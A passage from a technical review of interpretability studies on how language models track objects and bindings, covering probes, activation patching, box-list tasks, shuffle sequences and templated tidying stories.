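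Their patching experiment, in which T5 behaved as if two beakers were empty, is harder to dismiss because it changed what the model wrote. It also worked on BART, where 57.7% of the instructions made sense with both beakers empty, compared with 20.4% and 16.1% without the patch. Kim and Schuster reply that the patched vectors always came from a text in which somebody drained the beaker completely. The experiment therefore shows that "drain" changes the vectors for the beaker's description and that the model uses this change. It doesn't show that those vectors hold the beaker's current contents in general. Testing that would require an operation such as pouring, where the result depends on what was there before. In their own task, Kim and Schuster deliberately left out any operation that empties a whole box.

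### A decoder that keeps the record itself

Liu tried to decode the location of every object after every sentence of a bAbI story, not just the final state. This should be a better test of a running record, but the decoder that reached 98.1% could do the tracking itself, without the model's layers. Comparing it with weaker decoders shows how it could do this.

That decoder derives each object's location from where people are and who holds what:

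If somebody holds the object, its location is the holder's location. Otherwise, its location is the same as after the previous sentence.

In a short story about Mary and a football, the rule fills in the last column from the other two:

| Sentence | Mary's location | Holder of the football | Football's location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary went to the kitchen. | Kitchen | Nobody | Unknown |
| Mary picked up the football. | Kitchen | Mary | Kitchen |
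| Mary went to the garden. | Garden | Mary | Garden |
| Mary dropped the football. | Garden | Nobody | Garden |
| Mary went to the office. | Office | Nobody | Garden |

The rule isn't enough by itself. Liu compared several decoders, all reading the same vectors from Qwen2.5-7B at the end of each sentence, and then gave the best of them the bare words instead:

| Decoder | Object locations correct |
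|---|---|
| Linear probe that names object locations directly | 42.0% |
| People and holders predicted separately for each sentence, then the rule | 46.2% |
| The same, plus a fixed tendency for things to stay as they were | 67.4% |
| The same, but the current sentence influences what changes and what stays | 98.1% |
| The last decoder, reading only the input embeddings of the current sentence | 98.5% |

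The second and fourth rows use identical vectors from the language model, but the decoder has a better memory in the fourth. A decoder with a good memory needs to get only the latest event from each vector, such as Mary going to the garden, and can keep track of everything else itself, as the last row confirms. The size of the language model also made little difference. The decoder reached 98.0% with a Qwen model of half a billion parameters, about the same as with the 7-billion-parameter model.

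The best results required both memory and the rule, and memory without the rule was much less useful. When Liu trained a decoder of the same type directly on object locations, it reached 51.5%.

The results in the second row are less prominent but more informative about Qwen itself. That decoder, which had no memory, identified a person's location correctly only 50.9% of the time and an object's holder 74.6%. This should have been easy if the vector at the end of each sentence held an up-to-date list of who was where. The list could still exist at other tokens or in a form that this decoder couldn't read. Liu accepts that only causal interventions could show how a model computes and uses such states.

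### The contents of a box appear when the question names it

Tang and colleagues ran probes and interventions on the boxes task. They mainly used CodeLlama-13B, a Llama model further trained on computer code, and repeated many of the tests on the larger Llama-3.1-70B and the smaller Gemma-2-2B.

The main comparison uses three sets of probes, each with one probe for every object that can appear in the task. Each probe takes as input the vector at the final "the" in a prompt ending "Box 1 contains the".

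- The *global* probes name the box that holds the object, or answer that no box does.
- The *local* probes say whether the object is in the box that the question names.
- The *mention* probes say whether the object appears anywhere in the text.

Each text mentions only a few of the 100 possible objects, so a probe could score very well by answering "no" every time. Tang and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on only the mentioned objects. By this measure, the global probes stayed below 0.3 in CodeLlama, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. The local probes reached nearly 0.9, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. The mention probes also did well. The final vector evidently contains information about which objects have been mentioned and which of them are in Box 1, but very little about where the others are.

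The 0.9 overstates the probes' performance, because most objects in a text are not in the box in question, so answering "no" is still usually right. Tang and colleagues report two better measures in an appendix. The local probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box (*recall*), and 57% of the objects they placed in the box were there (*precision*).

The model might keep its record somewhere other than the final "the", since by then it no longer needs the contents of the other boxes. The researchers also tried the full stop after the last operation and the other words of the question, but the final "the" gave the best results. They then probed the box number in each operation, where a model with a running record could store that box's new contents. Accuracy there was 88%, close to the 89% at the final "the". But recall was 29% and precision 13%, so most of the probes' predictions that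 an object was in the box were wrong. In Llama-3.1-70B, recall at the box number was 51% and precision 15%. The larger model may therefore keep a partial record, but not one that a linear probe can read reliably.

A model that works out a box's contents only after the question could still apply the operations in order, using successive layers. Suppose Box 1 starts with a peach, then somebody adds a watch and removes the peach. In the vector at the final "the", early layers might hold "peach", later layers "peach and watch", and still later layers "watch". Tang and colleagues trained probes to read the earlier states and found them around the same layers as the final state, not in earlier ones. The probes read the earlier states less accurately, as one would expect if they were picking up the objects that the states have in common. The same was true of Llama-3.1-70B. The model seems to collect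 the relevant sentences all at once.

CodeLlama is an awkward model for studying this because it often fails the full task. When one operation had affected the box in question and the box wasn't empty, it listed the exact contents 12.6% of the time. But in texts with a single "put", the first object it named was correct 91% of the time. The layer experiment used only texts that the model had answered correctly, and the experiments on single operations mainly concern the first object the model names.

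### Putting an object in adds a line to the list

Tang and colleagues found that the model treats a sentence like "Put the watch into Box 1" much like another entry in the opening list, which would let it account for the move without revising a record. They traced one circuit for objects in the list and another for objects that a later sentence puts into a box. Both circuits have the four groups of heads that Prakash and colleagues found using lists without moves.

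The two circuits share many of the heads that work at the final "the", where the model receives a position and retrieves the object, but few of the heads that first connect the object with its box. When the researchers swapped the groups of heads between circuits one at a time, the heads that read the original clause were the most interchangeable, although hardly any of them were the same heads. CodeLlama apparently has separate components for connecting object and box in "the peach is in Box 1" and in "put the watch into Box 1", and these components perform the same function.

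A patching test shows what the model passes on. The relevant parts of the two texts are:

| | Original text | Counterfactual text |
|---|---|---|
| First in the list | Apple, in Box 1 | Cake, in Box 3 |
| Second in the list | Jade, in Box 2 | Orange, in Box 1 |
| First "put" | Map, into Box 3 | Pear, into Box 1 |
| Second "put" | Photo, into Box 1 | Pin, into Box 3 |
| Box 1 contains | Apple and photo | Orange and pear |

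In the counterfactual, the answer is the second object in the list and the object of the first "put". When Tang and colleagues patched the middle-layer vector at the final "the" into the original run, the model's answer shifted to the jade and the map. Neither is in Box 1 in either text, but they are the objects at the corresponding places. The vector therefore carried places in the order of mention, the same kind of signal as an order ID. The researchers also isolated the directions within the vector that carry the place of a listed object. Patching only those directions worked just as well for an object that somebody had put in later.

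### Removal marks the object and ignores the box

Removal is harder to study because success means that the model doesn't output the removed object. Tang and colleagues first compared each text with a version that lacked the removal sentence. Adding "Remove the apple from Box 0" raised the model's next-word scores for most objects in the text, perhaps because the sentence helps to establish that an object should come next. The apple's score rose less than the others, so it fell in the ranking.

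It also fell, though not as far, when the removal was from one box and the question was about another. This suggests that the model mostly removes the apple from the whole world and only slightly from a particular box. The boxes task doesn't penalise this because each object exists only once, so an object removed from its box isn't in any other box either.

To find out where the model stores this, the researchers trained probes to classify each combination of an object and a box as never there, there now or removed. In a removal sentence, the probes detected "removed" at both the object's name and the box number, most clearly in roughly the fifth to tenth layers. The researchers then erased this information from one of the two tokens and had the model continue. When they erased it from the object's name in an early layer, CodeLlama's output again included the removed object, and usually still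 included the box's other contents. Erasing it from the box number did not have this effect, even across many layers at once. The model therefore uses a *remove tag* on the object's name. The more precise information that probes can detect at the box number doesn't seem to affect the answer.

Word order helps explain why the tag is global. When a GPT-style model processes "hat" in "Remove the hat from Box 0", it hasn't reached "Box 0" yet, so the vector for "hat" can encode that the hat is being removed but not which box it is being removed from. Tang and colleagues put the object before the box in every sentence, so their results don't show whether "From Box 0, remove the hat" would produce a more precise tag.

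In "put" sentences, the researchers found an *exist tag* on the box number rather than on the object. Erasing it made the model leave out the new object but keep the old ones. A "move" combines both operations, with a remove tag on the object and an exist tag on the box that receives the object.

The tags don't form a running record. A probe that could read "removed" within a removal sentence did little better than guessing at recovering earlier removals from a later sentence. The information at the box number also became harder to read as operations accumulated, while the tag on the object stayed about as clear. Tang and colleagues don't know why the model relies on the cruder signal.

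The researchers also don't know how the final "the" picks up the tag. They patched whole removal sentences to test whether removal, like "put", uses places in the order of mention, and got the predicted answer only about 15% of the time. Training on code probably doesn't explain the global effect, since the researchers saw it in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B, which they say were not trained on code. The effect didn't appear clearly in Llama-2-7B.

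### A hat that was never in Box 0

If removal is global, a model should fail when a text removes something from the wrong box. For example:

> The pill is in Box 0, the coin is in Box 1, the rope is in Box 2, the hat is in Box 3, the lamp is in Box 4. Remove the hat from Box 0. Box 3 contains the

The hat was never in Box 0, so the instruction has no effect and the answer is "hat". According to Tang and colleagues, the model tags the second "hat" as removed before it reaches the name of the box. The question at the end correctly directs the model to the fourth place in the list, which would normally produce "hat". But the tag lowers the score of "hat" for questions about any box, so a different word can score highest.

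Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts of this type and 300 for each of two other situations in which a global removal would give the wrong answer. The last two columns show how often each model wrongly treated the object as gone:

| Test | Example | Correct answer | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from a box that doesn't hold the object | The hat is in Box 3. Somebody removes the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | Hat | 84% | 49% |
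| Two objects with the same name | Box 0 holds a pill, Box 3 a jar and a pill. Somebody removes the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | Jar and pill | 56% | 27% |
| An object that comes back | Box 0 holds an apple, Box 1 a peach. Somebody removes the peach, then puts it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | Apple and peach | 62% | 1% |

The models fail most often on the hat, but it isn't the fairest test. A person might assume that the writer meant Box 3 and got the number wrong, which would make it sensible to leave out the hat. That explanation doesn't apply to the pills, and both models still fail often on them.

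CodeLlama fails on the peach example, but Llama-3.1-70B almost never does. If a removal tag suppressed the peach everywhere and permanently, Llama would fail too, so in the larger model a later "put" must be able to override an earlier removal. Global removal describes CodeLlama well, but only some of what Llama does.

Erasing the remove tag often corrected the mistakes, which is the best evidence that the tag caused them. At the most effective layer, it corrected 66% of CodeLlama's failures and 59% of Llama's on the hat, and 73% and 74% on the pill. On the peach, it corrected only 24% of CodeLlama's failures. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model also has to get the order of the two operations right, which erasing a tag can't fix. Llama's figure for the peach is 50%, but Llama failed on only 1% of the peach texts, so that can only be a handful of cases.

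### Models that do combine the moves

Some models do compute changing states through their layers. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models on sequences made up only of shuffles. Each token stands for one way of rearranging three or five objects. For instance, 42315 swaps the first and fourth objects and leaves the others in place. They generated a million sequences of 100 shuffles, used 90% of them for training, and had the models output the current arrangement after every shuffle. Most of the experiments used Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text.

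The obvious method is to apply the shuffles one at a time, but with one shuffle per layer a model would need about 100 layers. There is a faster way, because shuffles are *associative*, meaning that they can be grouped freely as long as their order stays the same:

> a₀a₁a₂a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃)

A model can therefore combine neighbouring shuffles into pairs, then pairs into fours, and fours into eights. At the eighth shuffle, the vector would develop like this:

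| Step | Shuffles that the vector combines |
|---|---|
| Start | a₇ |
| After 1 step | a₆a₇ |
| After 2 steps | a₄a₅a₆a₇ |
| After 3 steps | a₀a₁a₂a₃a₄a₅a₆a₇ |

Each step doubles the number of consecutive shuffles a vector covers, so seven steps are enough for 100 shuffles. Until the last step, the vector holds the combined effect of the most recent shuffles rather than an arrangement of the objects. That effect is the same however the objects were arranged before those shuffles.

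Li, Guo and Andreas used patching to test whether the model works by doubling. They ran two sequences that differed only in the first shuffle, then restored the original sequence's vectors at a single layer, from the beginning up to some token. If the model works by doubling, information about the first shuffle should travel further along the sequence with each layer, and the stretch that must be restored to recover the original answer should grow exponentially. They found that it did. The share of arrangements that a linear probe could read also rose roughly exponentially from layer to layer.

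Some of the models added a shortcut. Any shuffle can be done as a series of two-object swaps, and the number of swaps for a given shuffle is either always odd or always even. This is the shuffle's *parity*. These models first computed the parity of the whole sequence, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then combined shuffles to find the correct arrangement in the remaining half. Sometimes the order of the training data alone determined whether a model learned the shortcut. Models without it generally did better on sequences longer than those in training.

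The researchers found no model that went step by step. They caution that their patching and probing results are consistent with these methods but don't prove that a model uses exactly them. Still, these models are very different from CodeLlama, because at the end of the network the vector at every shuffle contains the arrangement so far, which is a running record in the plainest sense.

### Why the results differ

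Tang and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from whether the operations name the objects. "Put the watch into Box 1" names the watch, so the model can copy the answer from the text. The code 42315 names no object, and working out what it puts in the fourth place requires knowing what was in the first. If a text keeps naming the objects, the model has little need to represent the states in between.

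*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction mathematically, between tasks in which each update overwrites the old value and harder tasks in which the new state can depend on the old one in any way. The standard box operations fall in the easier group. A model can find the peach by looking for the last operation that names it and ignoring everything else. If no operation names it, the peach is still where it was first listed. With shuffles, no single operation is enough to determine where an object is.

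This shortcut also matches Llama-3.1-70B's mistakes fairly well. The last operation that names the hat is a removal, so the shortcut gives the wrong answer. It also fails with two pills because it doesn't distinguish between them. It gives the right answer for the peach, because the last operation that names the peach puts it into Box 0. However, Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and a model that strictly followed the shortcut would have missed the hat in every text, not in 49% of them.

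The two studies also differ in training. Li, Guo and Andreas trained their models to give the arrangement after every shuffle, so the models had to have it ready at every token. A model trained on ordinary text only has to predict the next word, which usually doesn't depend on the contents of seven boxes. Comparing CodeLlama on boxes with Pythia on shuffles therefore can't separate the effect of training from the effect of naming the objects.

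*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) provides a little evidence from an experiment on swaps. Gemma and Llama models were given a list with a rabbit in Box R, a sock in Box S and a toy in Box T. The next sentence told them to swap the items in Boxes R and S, without naming the items, and they were then asked what Box R contained. The models had been trained to follow instructions in general, but not specifically to handle swaps. If models failed to update a record only because the objects were named, they might be expected to update one in this task.

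The models didn't seem to keep a running record. Oh and Demberg used patching to trace the route of each piece of information. Information about the sock went directly to the answer from the place where the list first mentions the sock. If the model had rewritten the contents of Box R at the swap, that information should have passed through the vectors for Box R. Information about the boxes took effect mainly from the swap sentence onwards, and patching the token just before the answer had a stronger effect than patching the end of the swap sentence.

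Oh and Demberg conclude that the model leaves the original pairs alone and redirects the question. Box R has binding ID 0 and Box S has binding ID 1. The swap adds a rule that exchanges the two numbers:

> 0 → 1, 1 → 0, and every other ID stays the same

For a question about Box R, the model starts with ID 0, applies the rule to get ID 1, and retrieves the sock, which has ID 1 in the original list. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to do this with 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads.

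One group of heads handles the redirected pointer. The researchers wrote a counterfactual that lists Box S first and Box R second, so that after the swap the answer is the first object. They copied only these heads' attention pattern, meaning which tokens the heads select, into the original run. The score of "rabbit", the first object in the original list, rose by 6.79. In a control, the counterfactual kept the order of the boxes and replaced the sock with an egg. Copying the pattern then raised the score of "egg" by only 0.26, so the heads were passing on where to look rather than the name of an object.

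Naming the objects therefore can't be the whole reason pretrained models don't update a record. But a single swap requires little tracking. Oh and Demberg got consistent results with more boxes and with one extra, irrelevant swap, but neither change requires the model to apply one redirection to the result of another. A question after ten overlapping swaps would require that, and the models trained on shuffles learned to combine moves through their layers to do this kind of task.

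## Do models follow objects better in short stories than in box lists?

Small models score much better on the short stories of Drożdż and Heilbron than earlier results on box lists would suggest. A model with 410 million parameters matched people on the stories, while several models with 7 billion parameters did worse than an informed guess on box lists once a box's contents had changed. But the stories also had an easier question and an easier way of answering it, so the scores alone don't show that the story form helps.

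### Box lists and the case for training on code

Most of the models that Kim and Schuster tested on the boxes task in 2023 failed it. Each prompt contained two worked examples, then a new list of boxes and operations, and the model had to write out the contents. An answer counted as correct only if it named every object in the box and no others, but the order didn't matter. The baseline randomly drew up to three objects from those mentioned in the same clause as the box, which is a much better guess than drawing from the whole text.

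GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Flan-T5, with up to 3 billion, mostly repeated the opening description, which is correct only for boxes whose contents end up unchanged. Only GPT-3.5 consistently beat the baseline on changed boxes, and it was still right more than 25% of the time after seven operations on the same box.

GPT-3.5 did well when the worked examples used different words from the test, with "containers" instead of "boxes" and "take out" instead of "remove". It did less well when it had to work out from context which object an instruction meant. One version of the task included instructions to move "the contents of Box 2" without naming them. Another version referred to "the guitar" when there was a red one and a blue one, and only the box's current contents showed which was meant. Accuracy fell quickly towards the baseline as these operations accumulated. Of all the instructions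 in the boxes task, these are the most similar to "the wretched thing" in Marta's story.

Kim and Schuster compared six models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series to find out what set GPT-3.5 apart. The three trained on large amounts of code did better than the three trained mainly on text. One of the code models had not been trained on human feedback, so feedback could not explain the difference. They suggested that models learn tracking from code because programmers have to keep track of the values of variables.

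OpenAI had published little about how its models differed, so Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 with open models. They paired each base model with a version that its developers had trained further on code. The table shows the percentage of boxes for which each model gave the exact contents, by the number of operations that had affected the box:

| Model | None | One | Two | Three |
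|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 41 | 18 | 13 | 12 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 72 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 97 | 58 | 34 | 24 |
| Gemma 7B | 96 | 46 | 14 | 9 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 91 | 54 | 22 | 14 |
| Llama 2 7B | 66 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Code Llama 7B | 91 | 14 | 12 | 8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 77 | 25 | 16 | 13 |
| Code Llama 13B | 96 | 61 | 33 | 25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 99 | 72 | 44 | 31 |
| Code Llama 70B | 99 | 77 | 54 | 47 |

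The first column requires only copying. The original Llama 7B got 97.9% of the untouched boxes right but 4.3% of the others, where the baseline gets about 14%. Its average over all boxes was 28.7%, above the baseline's 21.1%, so the average alone would misleadingly suggest a little tracking.

Every code model in the table scores higher than its partner on boxes that an operation has affected. The gain is largest for DeepSeek, whose developers added 2 trillion tokens of code, compared with 500 billion for Code Llama. Further training on mathematics has no consistent benefit. Arithmetic training helped Llama-7B with lists in which nothing moves, but it raised the model's score on affected boxes only from 4.3% to 5.9%.

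This is good evidence that extra training on code helps with box lists, but not that a model needs it. Llama 2 70B, with no extra code training, did better than Code Llama 13B. Training Llama 2 7B for conversation raised its accuracy after one operation from 5% to 36%, a much bigger gain than it got from code. No pair included a version trained on the same amount of additional ordinary text, so some of the benefit of code training may come from more training of any kind.

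Scores on box lists also depend on how researchers run the test. When Kim and colleagues used software that forced answers into the required format, Llama 2 70B's overall accuracy rose from 55% to 62%. GPT-3.5 did slightly worse without the two worked examples.

A much smaller model can learn the task from examples. Kim and Schuster trained T5-base on box lists, and it became almost perfect on new lists of the same kind. A copy that started from random weights, with no earlier training on text, mostly answered that the box was empty. So T5's earlier training on text helped, even if the model couldn't do the task without also being trained on box lists.

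Newer models also make the early failures look less fundamental. GPT-4 did considerably better than GPT-3.5 on all three versions of the boxes task, although it too got worse with more operations. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 could track states in three synthetic tasks, especially when they wrote out their reasoning.

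### Stories about tidying a room

Drożdż and Heilbron wanted a test closer to ordinary reading, and one that people could take too. Their stories about someone tidying a room come in five levels of complexity:

| Level | Objects | Places | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | One | The object goes into a place and stays there |
| 2 | One | Two | The object moves from one place to the other |
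| 3 | Two | Three | Both objects move |
| 4 | Three | Three | The moves of different objects are interleaved |
| 5 | Four | Four | As in level 4, with one more object and place |

For the *explicit* questions, people and models had to name the object's final location. For the *implicit* ones, people chose between two continuations of the story, in only one of which the object was taken from its actual location. For models, the researchers added up the log-probabilities that the model assigned to the words of each continuation, and counted the answer as correct if the right continuation had the higher total.

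The 48 human participants, native English speakers recruited online, read stories from the first four levels. They had up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to read and answer the question. Drożdż and Heilbron excluded a participant's results on any task where they scored below 50%, which left 41 people for the explicit questions and 43 for the implicit ones.

People answered 75.3% of explicit questions and 79.3% of implicit ones correctly. Between levels 1 and 4, their accuracy fell from 87.2% to 65.0% on explicit questions and from 89.0% to 76.0% on implicit ones. Harder stories are also longer, so the researchers varied which object they asked about. The object's position in the story made no significant difference, but complexity still did. The number of things to follow apparently limited people's accuracy.

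Two models from 2024, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, were close to perfect at every level. Drożdż and Heilbron tested smaller models to find out where the ability begins. On the implicit test, the Pythia series improved with every increase in size, from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. The researchers report human-level accuracy from 410 million parameters upward. Like people, the models did worse on more complex stories, and the drop was generally smaller in larger models. In the OLMo 2 series, the drop was 18 percentage points at 1 billion parameters and 7 at 13 billion.

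Drożdż and Heilbron used stories with nonsense words or improbable objects, such as a cathedral or happiness, to check whether models were relying on where people usually keep things. The models assigned the nonsense-word versions at least 10^17 times less probability than the originals, yet accuracy on the altered stories stayed within 3 percentage points of accuracy on the standard ones. This rules out the possibility that a model places the key in the box because keys and boxes go together.

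### What "human-level" means here

The human scores are surprisingly low. In a level 1 story, Dora puts a book into a basket and then checks her phone, and people failed to say where the book was in about one in eight such stories. Nobody's memory is that limited, so some errors must come from inattention or the time limit. The limits also put people at a disadvantage by Kim and Schuster's standard, which holds that a fair comparison lets people reread the text. Drożdż and Heilbron chose the limits to capture what readers pick up as they go rather than what they can work out.

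The implicit test also has only two options. Somebody who knew 59% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 79.3%, the human average. Guessing helps far less in the boxes task, because a model has to produce the complete contents of a box.

Small models look much weaker on explicit questions. The Pythia models and the base versions of OLMo 2 did no better than chance, but this is weak evidence about tracking because they hadn't been trained to answer questions. The versions of OLMo 2 trained to follow instructions, which are a better test, scored 55.3% at 1 billion parameters, 65.6% at 13 billion and 93.5% at 32 billion. Only the largest beat the human average of 75.3%. The averages aren't strictly comparable, since 64% of the models' stories came from levels 4 and 5, while people never saw level 5 and got 44% of their stories from levels 1 and 2. Still, the claim that tracking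 reaches the human level below 1 billion parameters is based on the implicit test.

Drożdż and Heilbron argue that the implicit test is more sensitive for small models because it doesn't also require them to answer questions. Their results support this. Instruction training improved OLMo 2's explicit scores by as much as 52.4 points but didn't improve its implicit scores, and the 1-billion-parameter model's implicit score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. The training seems to have taught the models to report an object's location rather than to track it. But if having to write an answer hides what a small model can do with a story, it may also have hidden what small models could do with box lists.

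### One sentence is enough

Drożdż and Heilbron did not test their stories against a simple rule that uses no record of the events. The analysis below is not theirs, and it relies on the 22 example stories that they print. The rule is:

> Find the last sentence that names the object. Answer with the last place named in that sentence.

In one level 4 story, Mia puts a pen into a small box. She notices a coin in a drawer, moves the coin to a basket and finds a wallet there. Then she puts the wallet into the small box and stretches. The question is where the coin is. The correct answer is the basket, which is also the last place named in the last sentence that mentions the coin.

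The rule gives the right location in all 22 examples, across all five levels and both kinds of question. It works just as well for a pothlard or a cathedral, so the controls for unusual objects don't exclude it. Varying the object's position doesn't exclude it either, but does exclude the cruder rule of answering with the last place named anywhere in the story. For Mia's coin, the cruder rule gives the box.

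Questions about what a place holds would be harder to answer this way:

| Question about Mia's story | Answer | What a reader has to combine |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the coin? | Basket | Nothing; one sentence is enough |
| What is in the small box? | Pen and wallet | Two sentences, far apart |
| What is in the basket? | Coin | The sentence that puts the coin and the wallet there, and the later one that takes the wallet away |

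The boxes task uses the second kind of question. For a box with a long history, a model has to find every object that was ever in it and check whether each one is still there. It can lose all credit by missing one object, whereas in the stories it only has to find one.

The rule gives right answers for the right reason as long as every move names the object and its destination in one sentence, because the latest such sentence then states where the object is. It fails for the key in Marta's story because the sentence that says the key was left in the lock calls it "the wretched thing". It also fails on much plainer texts. When Mary picks up a football, walks to the garden and drops it, the last sentence that names the football doesn't name a place. In this respect, the simulator's stiff sentences require more inference than the smoother ones about tidying a room. Drożdż and Heilbron begin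 their paper with an inference of this kind, that a box is empty once someone takes out its only key, but none of the printed examples requires one.

None of this shows that Pythia uses the rule. Twenty-two examples are a small sample, although the rest are probably similar because the stories have a fixed structure. The decline with complexity doesn't show whether Pythia uses the rule either. A model that applied the rule perfectly would do equally well at every level, but one that sometimes picked the wrong sentence would make more mistakes as the number of objects grew. Drożdż and Heilbron say that a model's answers can't reveal its method, and they suggest that models may switch between real tracking and shortcuts.

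### Continuations that differ in two places

The implicit test has another weakness, which also shows up in the printed examples. In a level 2 story, Emma puts a wallet into a bag and then moves it to a box. The two continuations have her move it again:

| Continuation | Takes the wallet from | Puts it into |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Box | Bag |
| Wrong | Bag | Basket |

Only the place she takes the wallet from matters, but the continuations also differ in where she puts it, and the total log-probability includes both places. The story has already mentioned the box and the bag but not the basket. A model that simply gave higher probability to words already in the story would therefore rank the right continuation higher without tracking where the wallet was.

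The destinations differ in all 11 printed pairs, but repetition favours the right answer only in the pairs from levels 1 and 2. Those levels account for 100 of each model's 550 trials. If a model got all 100 right through repetition and guessed on the others, it would score 59%, far below Pythia's best. The smallest Pythia scored 53.5%, which suggests that the wording does little to help a model that can't track objects. A cleaner test would still use the same destination in both continuations.

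Researchers have used the same kind of scoring on box lists, where it has given misleading results. BabyLM, a competition to train models on small amounts of text, includes a multiple-choice version of the boxes task. As *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) explains, the model's answer is the option whose words have the highest total log-probability. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) reports that masked models, which learn to fill in missing words, scored about 42% on it before any training, because the scoring favoured some options for their length and word frequency. Those models also did best on boxes with five operations and worst on boxes with none, even though more operations make the task harder.

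Other BabyLM results are hard to interpret for similar reasons. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), models close to chance on a test of basic grammar scored up to 36.0% on the boxes, above a baseline model's 28.1%. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026), models with 58 to 705 million parameters scored between 13% and 25%. Some were larger than the Pythia model that matched people on stories, but they were trained on only 10 or 37 million words, while Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens. Their low scores therefore don't show that box lists are harder than stories when the scoring is the same.

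### Separating the story from the question

A fairer comparison would ask where an object is in a box list. *Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Li, Raman and colleagues, 2025) did this with a few older models. In its lists, for example, a hat starts in Box A and a glove in Box B, objects are moved, and the model has to complete "The glove is in the Box". GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached about 70% accuracy in the simplest cases but fell below 30% with more than five boxes.

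The one-sentence rule would also work on these lists, so the existence of an easy rule doesn't guarantee that a small model will follow it. This is some evidence that a list is harder than a story even when the question is the same. But it is weak evidence, because the stories never involve more than four places, and GPT-2 XL had to produce the answer rather than favour one of two continuations. The studies differ in several ways at once:

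| Study | Text | Question | Answer | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Schuster; Kim and colleagues | Box list | What does the box hold? | Write the full contents | Seven |
| BabyLM version | Box list | What does the box hold? | Most probable of several options | Seven |
| Li, Raman and colleagues | Box list | Where is the object? | Complete the sentence | Varied |
| Drożdż and Heilbron, explicit | Templated story | Where is the object? | Name the place | One to four |
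| Drożdż and Heilbron, implicit | Templated story | Where is the object? | More probable of two continuations | One to four |

Tasks written in natural-sounding language can still be hard. Li, Raman and colleagues also wrote short scenes in which friends share out fruit in a shop, and their models did substantially worse on these than on the boxes. The models had to work out by elimination who could have which fruit.

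The results on stories also don't settle whether training on code helps models track objects. Drożdż and Heilbron suggest that code may have helped earlier models with the program-like form of box lists rather than with tracking itself. That is plausible, but Pythia and OLMo 2 were both trained partly on code, as Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge, so the results can't show that a model learns to track objects from text without code. They also make no claim about longer fiction, where much larger models still do worse than people at finding plot holes.

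Box lists can also overstate a model's ability, since the standard operations never expose the global removal that Tang and colleagues found. Better questions would improve both tests, and the tidying stories need only a small change. A question about what Mia's basket holds would fit the existing templates and require a model to use information from two sentences of the story.

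## Do binding signals survive when a list is padded, reworded or turned into a story?

Some researchers have started from a binding mechanism they already understood from lists and made the text more natural step by step. Binding signals survive padding and modest rewording well, and researchers can still read them from short stories written by a language model. The evidence gets weaker as the text gets more natural, because researchers changed the signal in the lists and saw the answer change, but only read the signal in the stories.

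### Filler between the pairs

In Marta's story, a sentence about the weather comes between two mentions of the letter. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh and colleagues imitated such gaps by inserting up to 500 tokens of filler between neighbouring groups in a list. The filler came from 1,000 prepared sentences that mention nothing a model would need to track, such as "this is a known fact". They then repeated the patching experiment on Gemma 2 2B with box lists. In that experiment, the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms each predict a different answer.

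Making the text ten times longer changed very little. With still more filler, the lexical mechanism determined fewer of the answers, while answers at or near the position indicated by the patch became slightly more common. The positional signal also became less exact. With 10,000 tokens of filler, it had almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group, and remained stronger in the second half. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that the model's greater reliance on this weakened signal may explain why language models tend to miss information in the middle of long texts.

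Lists with more entities are also longer, so length might have caused the effects that the researchers attributed to the number of entities. To check, they padded lists of 3 to 19 groups to the length of a 20-group list. If length were responsible, all the padded lists should have given the same results as the 20-group list. Instead, each gave results close to those of its unpadded version. This suggests that a page of description in a story would disturb binding less than many characters would.

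Real description is harder than this filler, which was designed not to mention things that could compete for a place in the order of mention. The weather sentence in Marta's story mentions lunch, a path, a shed and mud, and any of them might take up a place. Such competition is plausible because Dai and colleagues' order IDs appeared even on unrelated objects and boxes.

### Different wording and more facts

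Gur-Arieh and colleagues also wrote 12 phrasings for the boxes task and 12 for the music task, and chose one at random for each group. For example, one object "is stored in" its box, while another "was left in" or "ended up in" its own. The three mechanisms followed the same pattern as before in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B, so they don't depend on repeating the same phrasing.

Each of these phrasings still names the object and its box in one short clause, but stories often rename things. If the lexical signal depends on the word "key" itself, a sentence about "the wretched thing" may do little to help the model answer a question about the key. When the researchers patched in a lexical or reflexive signal for an entity missing from the original text, the model relied on the less precise positional signal instead.

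Stories also give each person more than one attribute. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, by the three researchers who discovered order IDs, uses computer-generated passages of several sentences, with varied templates and paraphrases meant to resemble natural text. In one passage, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. Because Austin and Berlin are both linked to Jose, a model needs more than those links to answer where he lives now.

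In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the vector for each city encoded two numbers, one for the person and one for the kind of fact. Both followed the order in which the passage introduced them:

| | Fact 1: place of origin | Fact 2: current home |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
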